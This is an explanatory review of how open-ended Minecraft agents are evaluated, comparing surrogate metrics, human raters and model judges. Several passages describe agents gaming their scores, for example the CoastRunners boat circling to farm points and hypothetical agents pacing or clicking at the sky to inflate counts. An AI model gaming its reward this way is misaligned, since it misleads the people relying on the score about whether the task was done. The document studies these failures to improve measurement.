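# Evaluating open-ended game agents: surrogate metrics, human judgement and raters' preferences

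## What open-ended tasks are and how agents are scored on them

An open-ended task has no single correct outcome, and the game provides no signal of success. One example from Minecraft, the game used in much of this research, is building a house in the style of a given village. Many different houses would do, and nothing in the game's data shows when one is good enough. Researchers give such tasks to agents, which are programs that play a game, partly because much of what people want from AI systems is hard to express as a formula. They then need a way to tell whether one agent did better than another.

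### Minecraft

Minecraft, a game about digging and building, is the best-selling video game, with more than 425 million copies sold. Its world is made of cubes, called blocks, of materials such as dirt, stone, wood and ore. Players can break a block, carry it in an inventory as an item and place it somewhere else. Crafting turns items into other items by fixed recipes. For example, a log makes planks, planks make sticks, and planks and sticks together make a wooden pickaxe. That pickaxe can break stone, which is used to make a better pickaxe. Players can also farm, fight monsters or build cathedrals, but the game doesn't require any of these activities.

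The game generates the landscape as the player walks into it. Regions with their own terrain, such as plains, deserts or mountains, are called biomes, and some contain villages with houses and computer-controlled villagers. A number called the seed determines how the world is generated. In the same version of the game, the same seed produces the same world, so two agents can start in the same place and face the same terrain. An episode is one run of an agent, from the starting state to the end of the task or the time limit.

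Some agents look at the screen image and choose key presses and mouse movements, typically 20 times a second. Others write short programs that control the character through a software library, then read text describing what happened.

### A task the game can score

For years the standard Minecraft task was to obtain a diamond, a rare item from deep underground. In the contest described in *MineRL Diamond 2021 Competition* (Kanervisto, Milani and colleagues, 2022), each agent had 15 minutes of game time per episode and earned a reward the first time it obtained each of twelve items on the path to the diamond. The rewards rose from 1 for a log and 2 for planks to 256 for an iron pickaxe and 1,024 for the diamond itself. An agent's final score was its average total reward over 100 episodes.

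The organisers weighted the diamond heavily to stop entrants from piling up points on the easy early items. The eleven items before it are worth 547 points in total, and a complete run is worth 1,571. An agent that made an iron pickaxe in every episode but never found a diamond would score 547, while one that found the diamond in 35 of 100 episodes and got nothing in the rest would score about 550. The best entry scored 645.55, with 21 diamonds in 100 episodes.

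Even this kind of scoring can miss successes. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) reports that the original version of the environment ended the episode when the agent broke the diamond ore. The diamond sometimes drops to the ground instead of going into the inventory, so many successful episodes ended before the agent could pick it up and earn the reward.

Agents have since become much better at tasks of this sort. An agent described by Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* learned only from recorded play and obtained diamonds, a task that takes more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions. Faldor, Singh and Raileanu (2026) reported in *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft* that four agents running Google's model had defeated the Ender Dragon, the game's final boss, in 27 hours and 14 minutes. The server log records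 this win, so nobody had to judge whether the agents had succeeded.

A game log can show what an agent achieved without showing how. Many agents call ready-made tools such as "mine this type of block", which look up the target in the game's memory, including ore behind solid rock that the agent has never seen. *EviCraft* (Yi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) restricted the tools to what the agent could have seen or touched. Three mid-sized models then obtained a diamond in 32% to 40% of runs, compared with 76% to 94% with the usual access. The usual score correctly records that an agent obtained a diamond, but it is poor evidence that the agent can search for one.

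### Four tasks it cannot score

The MineRL BASALT competition (Benchmark for Agents that Solve Almost-Lifelike Tasks), which ran at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2021 and 2022, set four open-ended tasks. *The MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (Shah, Wild and colleagues, 2021) defines each task in a paragraph of English and provides no reward function. The organisers also paid people to record demonstrations. The instructions to these players, reprinted in *BEDD* (Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2023), add time limits and more detailed rules.

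- **FindCave.** The agent starts on a plain and must find a naturally generated cave. Human players had three minutes, and could not dig down from the surface to reach one.
- **MakeWaterfall.** The agent starts in steep hills with two buckets of water, builds a waterfall and takes a scenic photograph of it. Minecraft has no camera, so in the original design the agent throws a snowball, and its view at that instant counts as the picture. Human players had five minutes.
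- **CreateVillageAnimalPen.** The agent starts in a village with building materials and animal food. It must build a pen next to one of the houses and lure in two animals of the same kind, so that they could breed. Human players had five minutes, had to include a gate, and were not to harm the village; taking animals from an existing pen counted as harm.
- **BuildVillageHouse.** The agent must build a new house in the style of the village without damaging anything, using materials that it already has. Human players had twelve minutes, and had to finish by looking slowly around the house. They didn't need to copy a neighbouring house exactly, and the organisers said they would rather see small departures within the same style.

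A program could check parts of this, for instance that two cows stand inside a closed fence, but the rest is harder to check. Shah, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Retrospective on the 2021 MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback*, chose concepts that "cannot be easily identified programmatically", and simple checks do seem to fail quickly. An agent that dug itself a hole would pass a test for "underground, surrounded by stone". The organisers' example agent in 2021, which imitated human play, learned to walk up to waterfalls but rarely made one. It might well have passed a test for falling water in the final picture.

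The tasks also differ in how much judging success depends on taste. Most people would agree on whether an agent is standing in a cave, but they could easily disagree about whether a waterfall is scenic. Milani and colleagues write that the waterfall task involves "human aesthetic preferences" as well as completion.

*Creative Agents* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2023) describes the game as a tuple M = (S, A, P, ρ), where S is the set of possible states, A is the set of actions, P is the rule by which an action leads from one state to the next, and ρ is the distribution of starting states. An ordinary reinforcement-learning problem, in which an agent learns by trial and error, adds a reward function that gives a number to each step, and a better outcome is one with a larger total. An open-ended task replaces the reward function with a plain-language instruction *l*, and the agent is defined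 by the probability P(*a* | *s*, *l*) of taking action *a* in state *s* given that instruction. The tuple doesn't rank outcomes, so any ranking has to come from outside the game.

### Three ways of scoring

A surrogate metric is a quantity computed from game data and used in place of the quality that matters. The usual ones are distance travelled and items collected. Zhang and colleagues list Voyager, an agent that writes its own programs, and STEVE-1, which follows short text instructions, among the systems whose developers used them. Milani and colleagues used even cruder counts, with movement-key presses standing in for distance and right mouse clicks for blocks placed. They reasoned mainly that low counts indicate failure, since an agent that stays where it is has probably not found a cave and an agent that places no blocks has not built a house. A high count is much weaker evidence of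 success, partly because a right click can also open a chest.

In human evaluation, people called raters watch or inspect what the agents did. A rater can give each performance a mark, or make a pairwise comparison by saying which of two performances is better. BASALT asked raters to compare pairs of videos, and computed scores from their choices with a rating system called TrueSkill. In their 2021 proposal, BASALT's organisers, Shah and colleagues, called the difficulties of human evaluation "an unavoidable evil", because any other metric would probably need some formal specification of the task, and they had deliberately chosen tasks that were hard to specify.

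A model judge is a vision-language model, which takes in images and text and answers in text, used in place of human raters to score or compare performances. Zhang and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4V. They prompted it to act as a critic with high aesthetic abilities and gave it the building instruction and screenshots of the result. They then asked it either to choose the better of two buildings or to give marks out of ten for correctness, complexity, visual quality and functionality. Screenshots suit a finished building but would suit the animal pen less well, because a picture of the pen may not show what the agent did to the village along the way.

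### When a measure becomes a target

Each of these scores can stop measuring what it used to once somebody tries to raise it. The standard example is the boat-racing game CoastRunners. Most people think the goal is to finish the race quickly and ahead of the others, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route and gives none directly for progress around the course.

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, describes an agent trained on that score. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over the same three targets, timing each lap so that they had just reappeared. Although its boat caught fire, rammed other boats, went the wrong way and never finished the race, the agent scored on average 20 percent more than human players.

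Clark and Amodei had assumed that points would reflect the goal of finishing. That is reasonable enough for human players, who want to win and hit targets as they go, so their points rise with their progress. But nothing in the agent's training ensured that its points would rise with its progress.

DeepMind (2020) gave a more technical account, in which the points act as a shaping reward, a reward for steps on the way to a goal. Shaping rewards can change which strategy is best unless they are "potential-based", meaning that the agent is rewarded for the change in some value attached to each state. A boat would then gain nothing overall by circling back to the state it started from (ignoring any discounting of later rewards).

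Distance travelled would be exploitable in the same way. An agent trained to maximise it on the cave task could score well by running in a straight line and ignoring every hole in the ground. A team that builds twenty versions of an agent and publishes the one with the highest score is also optimising for the metric, though less strongly. Milani and colleagues suggested monitoring their key-press and click counts during training, but warned against optimising them directly because they are so easy to exploit.

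In *Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback*, a retrospective on the 2022 BASALT contest, Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues (2023) observe that entrants in competitions like theirs, where humans judge the agents, can usually find a way to rank high without following the intent of the contest. BASALT was meant to promote learning from human feedback, but the raters saw only videos of the results, not the methods behind them. The organisers therefore allowed any method and gave separate prizes for interesting research.

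### The complaint in *Creative Agents*

Zhang and colleagues wanted to score buildings that agents had made from instructions such as "a huge Minecraft volcano built of ice". They wrote that surrogate metrics "may not reflect the language instruction", and that human evaluation is laborious and "may be susceptible to subject preferences". Much of the later argument about how to score open-ended tasks depends on these two objections.

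The objection to surrogates is hard to dispute for building tasks, but how bad a surrogate is depends on the instruction. Distance travelled is a fair measure of how well an agent explores, and it has almost nothing to do with whether a volcano the agent builds looks like a volcano.

"Subject preferences" may be a slip for "subjective preferences", or "subject" may mean a person who takes part in a study. Either way, it refers to rater preference, the part of a judgement that reflects the rater's own taste. If one rater loves tall towers and another prefers small, tidy cottages, the winner will depend on which of them the researchers ask, even if both raters are careful and honest. Rater preference is different from carelessness and from shared errors, such as every rater overlooking the same missing door.

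In their 2021 proposal, Shah and colleagues accepted that raters might give weight to the wrong things. They did not see this as a major problem for a competition, where entrants should be trying to satisfy the raters anyway, but added that in real applications somebody would have to make sure that the judgements reflect real value.

*Creative Agents* asserts that rater preference is a problem but does not measure it. Zhang and colleagues make the claim twice, about BASALT and about GROOT, an agent that learns from gameplay videos, and cite no evidence either time. Their own 49 valid questionnaires, which covered four agents and 20 building instructions, could have provided some, but they processed the answers in ways that hide disagreement. For the pairwise comparisons they took the majority vote, so a split of 25 to 24 counts the same as 49 to 0. For the marks out of ten they standardised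 each person's scores and averaged them. Standardising usually means converting a mark *x* to (*x* − *m*)/*s*, where *m* and *s* are the mean and standard deviation of that rater's marks. This corrects for generous and stingy raters, but not for differences in taste, such as a rater who always puts towers above cottages. They report no figure for inter-rater agreement, which is how closely different people's judgements of the same performance match, and no hours or costs for the labour.

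The omission also matters for their own proposal, because they tested GPT-4V's reliability as a judge by comparing its verdicts with those of the human evaluators. If personal taste badly distorts human judgement, agreement with humans is weak evidence that GPT-4V judges well. If pooling 49 people removes most of the effect of taste, the complaint applies mainly to small panels, and human evaluation is more reliable than they suggest. Their published figures don't show which is true.

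## Computing surrogate metrics such as distance travelled and items collected

Surrogate metrics do not depend on raters' tastes, because a program computes them from data the game already records. Once the program is written, scoring costs almost nothing and the result is ready when the episode ends. The same recording always gives the same number, and teams that use the same definition can compare their agents without paying anyone to watch them. The number may not, however, match how people would judge the agent.

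Computing metrics automatically can save a lot of viewing time. Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022), in *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, averaged item counts over 2,500 episodes of 60 minutes each. Watching that much play at normal speed would take one person more than 300 eight-hour days.

The VPT agent learned by imitating about 70,000 hours of Minecraft videos from the internet. After seven passes through the videos, it began to get worse at predicting the actions of a separate group of hired players, but its item counts in the game did not fall notably. Anyone looking only at the prediction error would probably have concluded that the agent was getting worse at Minecraft.

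VPT (2022) and three agents from 2023, STEVE-1, Voyager and DIP-RL, were scored in similar ways. Agents have become far more capable since then, but these four papers show most of the ways to count distance and items, and several of the possible mistakes.

### Three distances from one walk

"Distance travelled" can mean at least three things. Suppose a program records the agent's horizontal position at each step as *p*₀, *p*₁, …, *p*ₙ, and |*a* − *b*| is the straight-line distance between positions *a* and *b*.

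- Path length is |*p*₁ − *p*₀| + |*p*₂ − *p*₁| + … + |*p*ₙ − *p*ₙ₋₁|, the total ground covered.
- Maximum displacement is the largest value of |*p*ₜ − *p*₀| at any step *t*, the furthest the agent ever got from its starting point.
- Final displacement is |*p*ₙ − *p*₀|, the distance from the starting point when the episode ends.

Suppose an agent walks 300 blocks east and then 280 blocks back. Its path length is 580 blocks, its maximum displacement is 300 and its final displacement is 20. At Minecraft's walking speed of about 4.3 blocks a second, the trip takes two and a quarter minutes.

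The right distance metric depends on the instruction. For "go exploring", maximum displacement is sensible because the agent did get 300 blocks away and shouldn't lose credit for coming back. Path length suits "patrol the village", where a good agent covers a lot of ground without going far. Final displacement suits "move away from here", and this agent does badly on it. "Go exploring and then come back" requires both maximum and final displacement, and a maximum of 300 blocks with a final value of 20 is close to a success.

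*STEVE-1* (Lifshitz, Paster and colleagues, 2023) used maximum displacement to evaluate an agent built on top of VPT. This metric fits because one of the agent's test instructions was "go explore".

Path length is the easiest of the three to inflate, because an agent can pace back and forth or run around a tree, much as the boat in CoastRunners circled its lagoon. Final displacement is the sum of every step's change in distance from the start, so a lap that ends where it began adds nothing to it. This is the "potential-based" property that DeepMind described. Circling also stops raising maximum displacement once the agent has reached the point on its circle farthest from the start, but running in a straight line raises all three.

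None of these distance metrics includes height, so an agent that digs 40 blocks straight down or builds a tower under its feet has a horizontal displacement of zero. This is a serious gap if the task involves caves.

The measured path length also depends on how often the program records the position. If it records the example agent only at the start, 200 blocks into the outward walk and at the end, the measured path is 200 + 180 = 380 blocks instead of 580, and the maximum displacement is 200 blocks instead of 300.

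*Voyager* (2023) reports that its agent travelled distances 2.3 times longer than the agents it was compared with. The paper's maps plot each agent's route by connecting the positions where the agent interacted with GPT-4, the language model behind it. This omits any detours between those positions, so the route is more complete for an agent that queries GPT-4 more often. If the 2.3 figure was calculated from the same positions, it could partly reflect how often each agent queried GPT-4.

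### What counts as an item collected

Item counts are similarly ambiguous. If an agent chops 6 logs, turns 5 into planks and then chops 4 more, it has collected 10 logs in total, held at most 6 at once and finished with 5.

Lifshitz and colleagues recorded the largest number of logs, seeds and dirt blocks in the agent's inventory at any point in the episode. They point out that this maximum is only a lower bound on what the agent collected, because the agent can throw items away, place them or use them for crafting. Unlike a running total, though, the maximum can't be inflated by repeatedly dropping the same log and picking it up again.

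Counting the items an agent holds at the end would be worse for some tasks. In one experiment, STEVE-1 received a prompt to gather dirt, then one to build a tower. The amount of dirt it held fell as it built, so an agent that built well would finish with very little.

Baker and colleagues counted how many of each item VPT collected or crafted per episode. They grouped dirt, gravel and sand as "basic mining", since players can gather these without tools, and tracked logs, planks and crafting tables separately. Players make most of their tools on a crafting table. VPT made an average of 0.19 crafting tables in an hour, while the hired players made 5.44.

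VPT's average implies that at most 19% of its episodes produced a crafting table, since each episode that did adds at least one to the total. The true share is lower if some episodes produced several. The human average is a strange target, because one table is enough to craft with and players probably make a sixth only to avoid walking back to an earlier one. The comparison is good evidence that VPT was bad at crafting, but an agent that made twenty tables an hour wouldn't be better than the humans.

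*Voyager* instead lists the kinds of item that each agent obtained, in three trials per method. Among the comparison agents, ReAct obtained four kinds in each of its first two trials and two in the third, while AutoGPT obtained eleven in its first. An agent can't raise this count by collecting more dirt, but the count depends on how finely the game divides its items. Oak logs and birch logs count as two kinds, although chopping them takes the same skill. An agent that happens to wander through several biomes will also pick up extra kinds. With only three trials, one lucky starting point could substantially affect the results.

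### The log count in DIP-RL

*DIP-RL* (Novoseller, Goecks and colleagues, 2023) counted only logs. Zhang and colleagues also list it among the systems scored by distance and items, which is right about items but not about distance.

DIP-RL is a training method for tasks without a reward. It grew out of a prize-winning entry to the 2022 BASALT competition, and it learns a reward function by treating human demonstrations as better than the agent's own attempts. However, it was tested on chopping trees, a task that the game can score easily, with one point per log. These points were hidden from the agent and used only to measure its progress. This is a good way to use a surrogate metric because the training did not directly optimise the log count, so the count remained an independent check on the quality of the learned reward.

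Other parts of the set-up also limit what the results show. The agent could collect at most four logs, so the score can't distinguish between two agents that both reach four. Every trial used the same seed and started the agent in identical surroundings, so it could have learned the way to one particular group of trees without learning to find trees in general.

Novoseller and colleagues reported the number of logs collected over the course of training and the maximum each method collected. For the methods that learned by playing, both figures came from the training runs themselves. A maximum over many attempts can depend heavily on one lucky episode, and a method with more attempts is more likely to have one.

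### Does the number reflect the instruction?

Computing the same metric under different instructions partly answers Zhang and colleagues' complaint that surrogates may ignore the instruction. Lifshitz and colleagues did this with STEVE-1, running ten episodes of two and a half minutes per instruction and using the same ten seeds for every instruction.

STEVE-1 gathered an average of 9.2 blocks of dirt when instructed to "get dirt", 2.7 when instructed to "collect seeds", and 0.7 when instructed to "break a flower". The gap between 9.2 and 0.7 is much better evidence that the agent was responding to its instructions than the 9.2 alone, which could just mean that the agent tends to dig.

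This comparison is especially useful for distance travelled. Lifshitz and colleagues suspected that travelling was a relatively easy task because VPT, the model they started from, already tended to run around and explore. An agent with that tendency could ignore the instruction "go explore" and still get a decent score.

The wording of the instruction also had a large effect. A longer prompt that asked for dirt in five different ways raised the average from 9.2 to 26.7. The metric therefore measures the agent and the prompt together, so a team may outscore one with a better agent by refining its prompts.

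Ten short episodes also leave a lot of uncertainty. The 95% confidence interval for "get dirt" runs from 5.7 to 12.7. The interval for "break a flower" starts at −0.2, although an agent cannot hold less than zero dirt. This suggests that the usual formula fits such small counts poorly.

### Comparing one paper's numbers with another's

Surrogate metrics are less comparable across papers than they look. Lifshitz and colleagues compared STEVE-1 with published results for a version of VPT that also took text instructions. The VPT results came from 1,000 five-minute episodes, while STEVE-1's came from ten episodes of two and a half minutes, and Lifshitz and colleagues marked the comparison with an asterisk. STEVE-1 still gathered 3.3 times as much dirt and travelled 2.2 times as far. The mismatch doesn't weaken this result, which is more impressive because STEVE-1 had half the time. The same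 ratios would have meant very little if STEVE-1 had been given twice as long as VPT.

The four papers' results are hard to compare. VPT's main counts come from an hour of play, DIP-RL's stop at four logs, and Voyager acts through a software library while the other three use key presses and mouse movements. Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2025) complained in *MCU*, a later set of Minecraft tests, that each agent had its own set of tasks. Even when papers use the same word for a metric, such as "distance", a fair comparison requires each to give at least the formula, the episode length, the seeds, the starting inventory and the controls.

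### Key presses and clicks

Milani and colleagues used movement-key steps as a surrogate for distance and right clicks as a surrogate for blocks placed. They computed both metrics for nearly 14,000 recordings of people doing the four BASALT tasks. Developers can compare their agents with these results.

The village house task had the most right clicks, at around 180 per episode, while the waterfall and animal pen tasks had between 20 and 40. Movement varied most in the cave task, as one would expect if some players start near a cave and others don't.

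Raw totals depend partly on how long a task lasts. Building a house took an average of 391 seconds, or about 7,800 steps at 20 steps a second, while searching for a cave took an average of 60 seconds, or 1,200 steps. Milani and colleagues suggest that movement per step might be a better measure, and they expect it to be highest for the cave task, which consists mainly of moving around.

They also treat episode length as a rough signal. An agent that takes much more or less time than people do may be doing something wrong, while a similar time is mildly encouraging but, they say, not definitive.

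These metrics are weak because they infer results from key presses and clicks. An agent that holds down the forward key against a cliff for the full three minutes of the cave task gets 3,600 movement steps, the highest possible total, without going anywhere. Milani and colleagues say that, besides placing blocks, the right click is used in these recordings only to open chests and use crafting tables, and that both are rare. But right-clicking in Minecraft also empties a bucket, which the waterfall task depends on, and opens a gate, which the animal pen task depends on. In those two tasks, 30 right clicks may mean well under 30 blocks placed.

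Even the dataset's success rate is a surrogate. A recording counts as a success if the player ended the episode manually instead of dying or running out of time, which happened in 95% of recordings. A player who gave up and ended the episode would also count as a success.

Milani and colleagues warn against optimising these counts, with good reason. An agent that clicked at the sky ten times a second would match the typical house builder's count in 18 seconds.

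### What happened when VPT trained for diamonds

Baker and colleagues optimised an item-based reward, although the goal of their task was to obtain items. After VPT had learned from videos, they trained one version further by trial and error, and it became the first computer agent to craft diamond tools.

Zheng and colleagues later tested this diamond-trained version on a wide range of tasks, alongside the version they say it was trained from. That earlier version was itself a VPT model fine-tuned on recordings of the first few minutes of the game. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored progress on each task from 0 to 1 based on frames from the videos, so the scores include any errors it made.

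The diamond-trained agent scored 0.90 on making a crafting table from scratch, against 0.30 for the earlier version. It scored lower on exploring, 0.70 against 0.90, and was also worse at finding forests, finding villages and climbing mountains. An agent needs a crafting table to get a diamond, but it does not need to climb a mountain.

The diamond results are odder, because the diamond-trained agent did better at mining a diamond from scratch (0.50 against 0.30) but worse at mining diamond ore (0.15 against 0.30). Zheng and colleagues' set-up is meant to supply the ore and the tools for the second task. The agent may have learned a routine that begins with an empty inventory and coped badly when it started halfway through, but the gap is small enough that this is only a guess.

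On the five building tasks, however, the diamond-trained agent did as well as the earlier version or slightly better, although neither scored above 0.40 on any of them.

Neither version takes instructions, so GPT-4o scored the agents' usual behaviour against tasks such as exploring or making a crafting table. The drop from 0.90 to 0.70 therefore shows a change in habits but doesn't prove that the agent had lost the ability to explore. That change is still a problem for anyone choosing a reward, and a team that looked only at diamonds would have missed it because that measure improved.

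### Checking outcomes from the game's state

*GameWorld* (Ouyang, Hu and colleagues, April 2026) is a benchmark that evaluates agents entirely on values read from games. It has 170 tasks across 34 browser games, including Pac-Man, Tetris and a Minecraft clone. The researchers added code to each game that reports its internal state, such as score, level, position, lives or coins. They chose 233 of these values by hand, about seven per game. They argue that reading the state avoids the errors made by model judges and by programs that interpret the screen.

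Each task has a starting score *b* and a target *τ*. If *q* is the best score that the agent reaches at any point in the run, then

progress = (*q* − *b*) / (*τ* − *b*),

with anything below 0 counted as 0 and anything above 1 counted as 1. The run is a success if the agent reaches the target within its budget of 100 actions. In the Minecraft clone, one agent had to mine a set number of blocks and got to 90% of the target before its actions ran out. It therefore scored 0.9 for progress and 0 for success.

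Like STEVE-1's use of the largest inventory, using the best score lets an agent keep credit for something it later loses. If the character dies, the game restarts and the agent continues with its remaining actions, keeping its best progress so far. A progress score is therefore weak evidence of whether the agent could play safely.

The measurements are quite stable. Ouyang and colleagues ran the full benchmark ten times for each of two models, under two kinds of controls, and the standard deviation of average progress was between 0.5 and 1.1 percentage points. This variation is small compared with the gap between the best agent they tested, at 41.9% progress, and a human novice, at 64.1%, but large enough to make the order of two closely ranked agents doubtful.

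Even with free scoring and no paid judges, running the models with reported costs came to about $815 in total.

Ouyang and colleagues describe some of their games as open-ended, but every task has a numerical target, unlike an open-ended task such as building a scenic waterfall. Computed metrics work for collecting items, surviving, reaching a place or finishing a level, and they could also cover parts of the BASALT tasks. For example, a program could count the village blocks that disappeared while an agent was building its house, and it might well catch damage that a person watching the video would miss.

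A metric computed from the game's state can't measure whether a new house matches its village, because no value in the state records that. Someone could compute the share of blocks in the house that also appear in neighbouring houses, but this would be another surrogate, and an agent could score perfectly with a solid cube of the right planks. Reading the state directly guarantees that the number is accurate, but not that it measures the intended goal. In CoastRunners, for example, the points were accurate, but an agent earned a high score without finishing the race.

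### The main surrogates compared

| Surrogate | What it detects | What it misses | How an agent can game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path length | Total movement over the ground | Whether the agent got anywhere; height | Pace back and forth or run in circles |
| Maximum displacement | The furthest point from the start | What the agent did on the way; digging and climbing | Run in a straight line and ignore everything else |
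| Final displacement | Whether the agent ended far from the start or near it | Everything in between | Run in a straight line, or stand still if the task is to return |
| Total items picked up | Gathering, including items used later | Whether the items served the task | Drop an item and pick it up again |
| Largest number held at once | Gathering in bulk | Items used before more arrive | Hoard items instead of using them |
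| Kinds of item obtained | Variety | Quantity, and how hard each item was to get | Collect near-identical variants, such as different types of log |
| Items crafted | Ability to follow recipes | Whether anybody needed the item | Make the same cheap item many times |
| Steps with a movement key held | Agents that barely try to move | Whether the agent actually moved | Hold the forward key against a wall |
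| Right clicks | Agents that build nothing | What each click did | Click at the sky, or open a chest repeatedly |
| Episode length | Agents that get stuck or stop too early | The quality of the result | Wait for the typical time and then stop |
| Progress towards a target in the game's state | How close the agent came to a numerical goal | Anything without a number in the state | Raise the number without doing what the designer wanted |

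## Defining creativity, quality and robustness so that people can rate them

When researchers can't measure a quality from game data, they have to ask people about it. Each rater can interpret a question as broad as "how good is this?" differently, so researchers split the quality into narrower questions. Through the wording of these questions, they decide some matters in advance and leave the rest to the rater's taste.

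The Generative Design in Minecraft competition (GDMC) gives its judges especially detailed guidance. Entrants write programs that build a settlement on terrain they haven't seen. *Comparing PCG metrics with Human Evaluation in Minecraft Settlement Generation* (Hervé and Salge, 2021) reprints the judges' instructions (PCG is procedural content generation, or making game content by algorithm). The jury includes experts in fields such as AI, game design and urbanism. Each judge walks through a program's settlements on three maps, then gives the program one score per category.

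| Who set the questions | What raters judge | How they answer | How the answers combine |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDMC organisers | Adaptability, functionality, narrative, aesthetics | A score from 0 to 10 for each | Mean over judges, then over categories |
| Zhang and colleagues | Correctness, complexity, quality, functionality | A mark for each, or a choice of the better building | Sum of the four marks, or one overall choice |
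| Zheng and colleagues | Task progress, action control, material usage, efficiency, error recognition, creative attempts | Five steps from 0 to 1, or a choice for each | Each dimension stays separate |
| Milani and colleagues | Points specific to each task, such as matching the village style | Mostly a choice between two players, with a few factual questions | A separate question about who was better overall |

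### Usefulness and looks

Functionality is fairly easy to turn into factual questions. GDMC judges consider whether they can walk everywhere, whether monsters can get in and whether food is easy to find. Zhang and colleagues ask whether a building has the necessary functions and structures, such as windows and entrances. Their question works for a house, but one of their instructions was to build a huge volcano out of ice, and raters have to decide for themselves which functions and structures a volcano needs.

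Appearance is harder to define. The GDMC instructions describe aesthetics as "not necessarily about beauty, but about a consistent look", and they direct judges to jarring features and the amount of variation between buildings. These criteria are narrower than beauty, but the first guiding question is still whether the settlement looks good. Zhang and colleagues define quality as a good visual appearance "from the perspective of aesthetics", which leaves the rating almost entirely to taste.

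Milani and colleagues ask raters separately which house better matched the style of the village and which was better-looking. A rater who dislikes the local style can then prefer the look of one house and still say that the other fits in better. A third question, about which player used the types of block found in neighbouring houses, is close to factual.

Their raters also say which player seemed more human-like. Milani and colleagues point out that this doesn't specify whether the human is a novice or an expert. An agent that keeps walking into fences might seem human-like to a rater picturing a beginner.

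### Creativity

Zhang and colleagues define creativity as the ability to give novel and diverse solutions, but none of their four criteria covers novelty or diversity. The closest is complexity, which measures whether the agent can create large and complex buildings. An agent that built the same ornate castle for every instruction could score high on complexity and quality each time and lose marks mainly on correctness.

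Raters cannot see diversity in a single building. GDMC's judges can assess it better because they see three settlements by the same program and consider whether the settlements differ in response to the terrain.

Zheng and colleagues score creative attempts directly. GPT-4o first writes criteria for each task, guided by examples. For building a house, the examples of creativity are unusually shaped rooms and distinctive furniture. For decorating a tree, they include colour coordination and symmetry. For digging three holes and filling one, the example is using different tools, such as hands or a pickaxe. Probably no one would call this creative, and swapping tools for no reason could lower the agent's efficiency score.

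The creativity score may also partly reflect general competence. STEVE-1 scored 7.7% for creative attempts on tasks that a program can check but 4.7% on creative tasks, and it did worse on the creative tasks in all six dimensions.

Error recognition has a different problem, since it is unclear how to score an agent that makes no errors. Under the scoring prompt, behaviour that doesn't relate to a criterion gets 0, so a flawless agent could get 0 for never correcting a mistake. But in a sample comparison of two agents stacking dirt blocks, the model judge chose the one with no noticeable errors, so the same flawless run could win a comparison and still get 0 when scored alone.

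### What a number means

GDMC ties its scale to human builders:

- **0:** the design shows no consideration of the criterion.
- **1 to 4:** it addresses some aspects.
- **5:** it looks human-made, at the level of a naive human builder.
- **6 to 9:** it matches expert work, such as a group of architects and city planners spending a year on a settlement. The top of this range might win a design prize.
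- **10:** it is superhuman, so good that the judge would be surprised if a dedicated group of experts had made it.

These descriptions make a 5 from one judge more comparable with a 5 from another, though each judge still has to imagine what a beginner would build. The steps are also uneven. Going from 4 to 5 means passing for a beginner's work, while going from 9 to 10 means surpassing a team of professionals. Averaging treats these steps as equal, so a 10 and a 0 have the same average as two 5s.

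Zheng and colleagues use two versions of their scale. Their paper describes five steps, from very poor (0) through fair (0.5) to excellent (1). The prompt for the model judge instead gives ranges, such as 0.4 to 0.6 for behaviour that "partially relates to the rules". "Fair" describes quality, while "partially relates" describes how much of the checklist the agent covered, so the same behaviour could easily get different scores under the two versions.

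Adding up marks can also rank a build that ignores the instruction above one that follows it. Suppose an agent receives the ice volcano instruction but builds a splendid stone castle, which gets 1 out of 10 for correctness and 9 for each of the other three criteria, or 28 in total. A decent ice volcano with 7 for correctness and 6 for everything else gets 25. One remedy would be to require a minimum mark for correctness before counting the rest.

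Scores in different categories may also measure partly the same thing. Hervé and Salge found a rank correlation of 0.88 between GDMC's narrative and aesthetics scores across ten settlement generators, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Adaptability and narrative correlated at only 0.37. Attractive settlements may tell better stories, or judges may form one overall impression that affects several scores, but ten generators are too few to conclude much more.

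### Asking for a score or a choice

Milani and colleagues argue for comparisons because it is hard to know how to score a half-finished task, or whether the same score would mean the same thing for another agent. Asking raters to choose the better of two results avoids some of these problems. A generous rater may give two houses 8 and 6 while a strict rater gives them 5 and 3, but both will pick the first house.

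A choice between two buildings doesn't show how good the winner is, because one can win even if both are bad. GDMC's scale lets judges rate every entry below a beginner's work. Zheng and colleagues recover some of this information by letting raters call a tie or answer "both are bad". Zhang and colleagues' prompt lets GPT-4V answer only left or right, so the model must pick one even when the buildings are equally good.

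An overall choice also leaves the weighting to the rater. One agent might build a lovely house but wreck a farm, while another builds a plain house and harms nothing. Milani and colleagues' raters decide how much the farm matters, and must justify their verdict in at least 100 characters. GDMC's organisers set the weights in advance, counting the four categories equally. Fixed weights make the result easier to interpret, but they may not match what anybody wants from a settlement.

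The narrower questions reveal strengths and weaknesses that an overall verdict hides. GoUp, one of the two best entries in the 2022 BASALT contest, created waterfalls at a rate fairly close to human players', but did much worse on the other questions, including choice of location and picture quality. Milani and colleagues also suggest checking the raters by including an agent that acts at random, which should score poorly on everything except avoiding harm.

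### Robustness as even scores

Zhang and colleagues measure an agent's robustness by the standard deviation of its overall scores across building instructions. The less the scores spread around their mean, the more robust they consider the agent. This differs from the usual meaning of robustness, which is that a system keeps working when conditions change.

Suppose two agents each attempt four buildings, with scores out of ten to keep the numbers small:

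- Agent A scores 4, 4, 4 and 4. Its mean is 4 and every score equals the mean, so its standard deviation is 0.
- Agent B scores 6, 8, 10 and 8. Its mean is 8, and its scores differ from the mean by −2, 0, 2 and 0. The squares of these differences average (4 + 0 + 4 + 0)/4 = 2, so its standard deviation is √2, or about 1.4.

Agent A is therefore more robust by this measure, even though B's worst building scores higher than A's best. Dividing each standard deviation by the mean doesn't change this, since A still gets 0. An agent that failed every task completely would also get a perfect robustness score.

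Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that better robustness doesn't necessarily mean better performance. In their own results, for example, an agent that used GPT-4 to describe a building before writing the code for it beat an agent without this step by a large margin on everything except robustness.

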